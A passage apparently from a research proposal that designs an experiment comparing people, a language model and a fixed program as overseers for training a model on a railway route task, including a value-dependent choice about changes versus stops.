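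The second stage would run the full training loop once with each overseer, starting from the same untrained X and using the same number of calls to H. The run with people would take the 800 hours and $16,000 given at the start of the section. This run might need fewer calls, since a modern language model in the role of H' would already understand the instructions, or more, since people are less consistent than a program. Near the end of training, people could also decide 200 randomly chosen cases that H' was deciding, to check that H' still decided as they would.

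The distance between two stations has a right answer, so the experiment would also need a question that depends on values. For example, the overseer might have to choose between a route with fewer stops and one with fewer changes for a passenger with heavy luggage. The program could choose only by an arbitrary rule, such as counting each change as three extra stops. The language model and the people would have to weigh changes against stops themselves. The experimenter could then compare each trained X's choices on new routes with those of people who had taken no part in the training. If the X that learned from the language model predicted those people's choices as well as the X that learned from people, a model could stand in for people on this value judgement, though perhaps not on harder ones.
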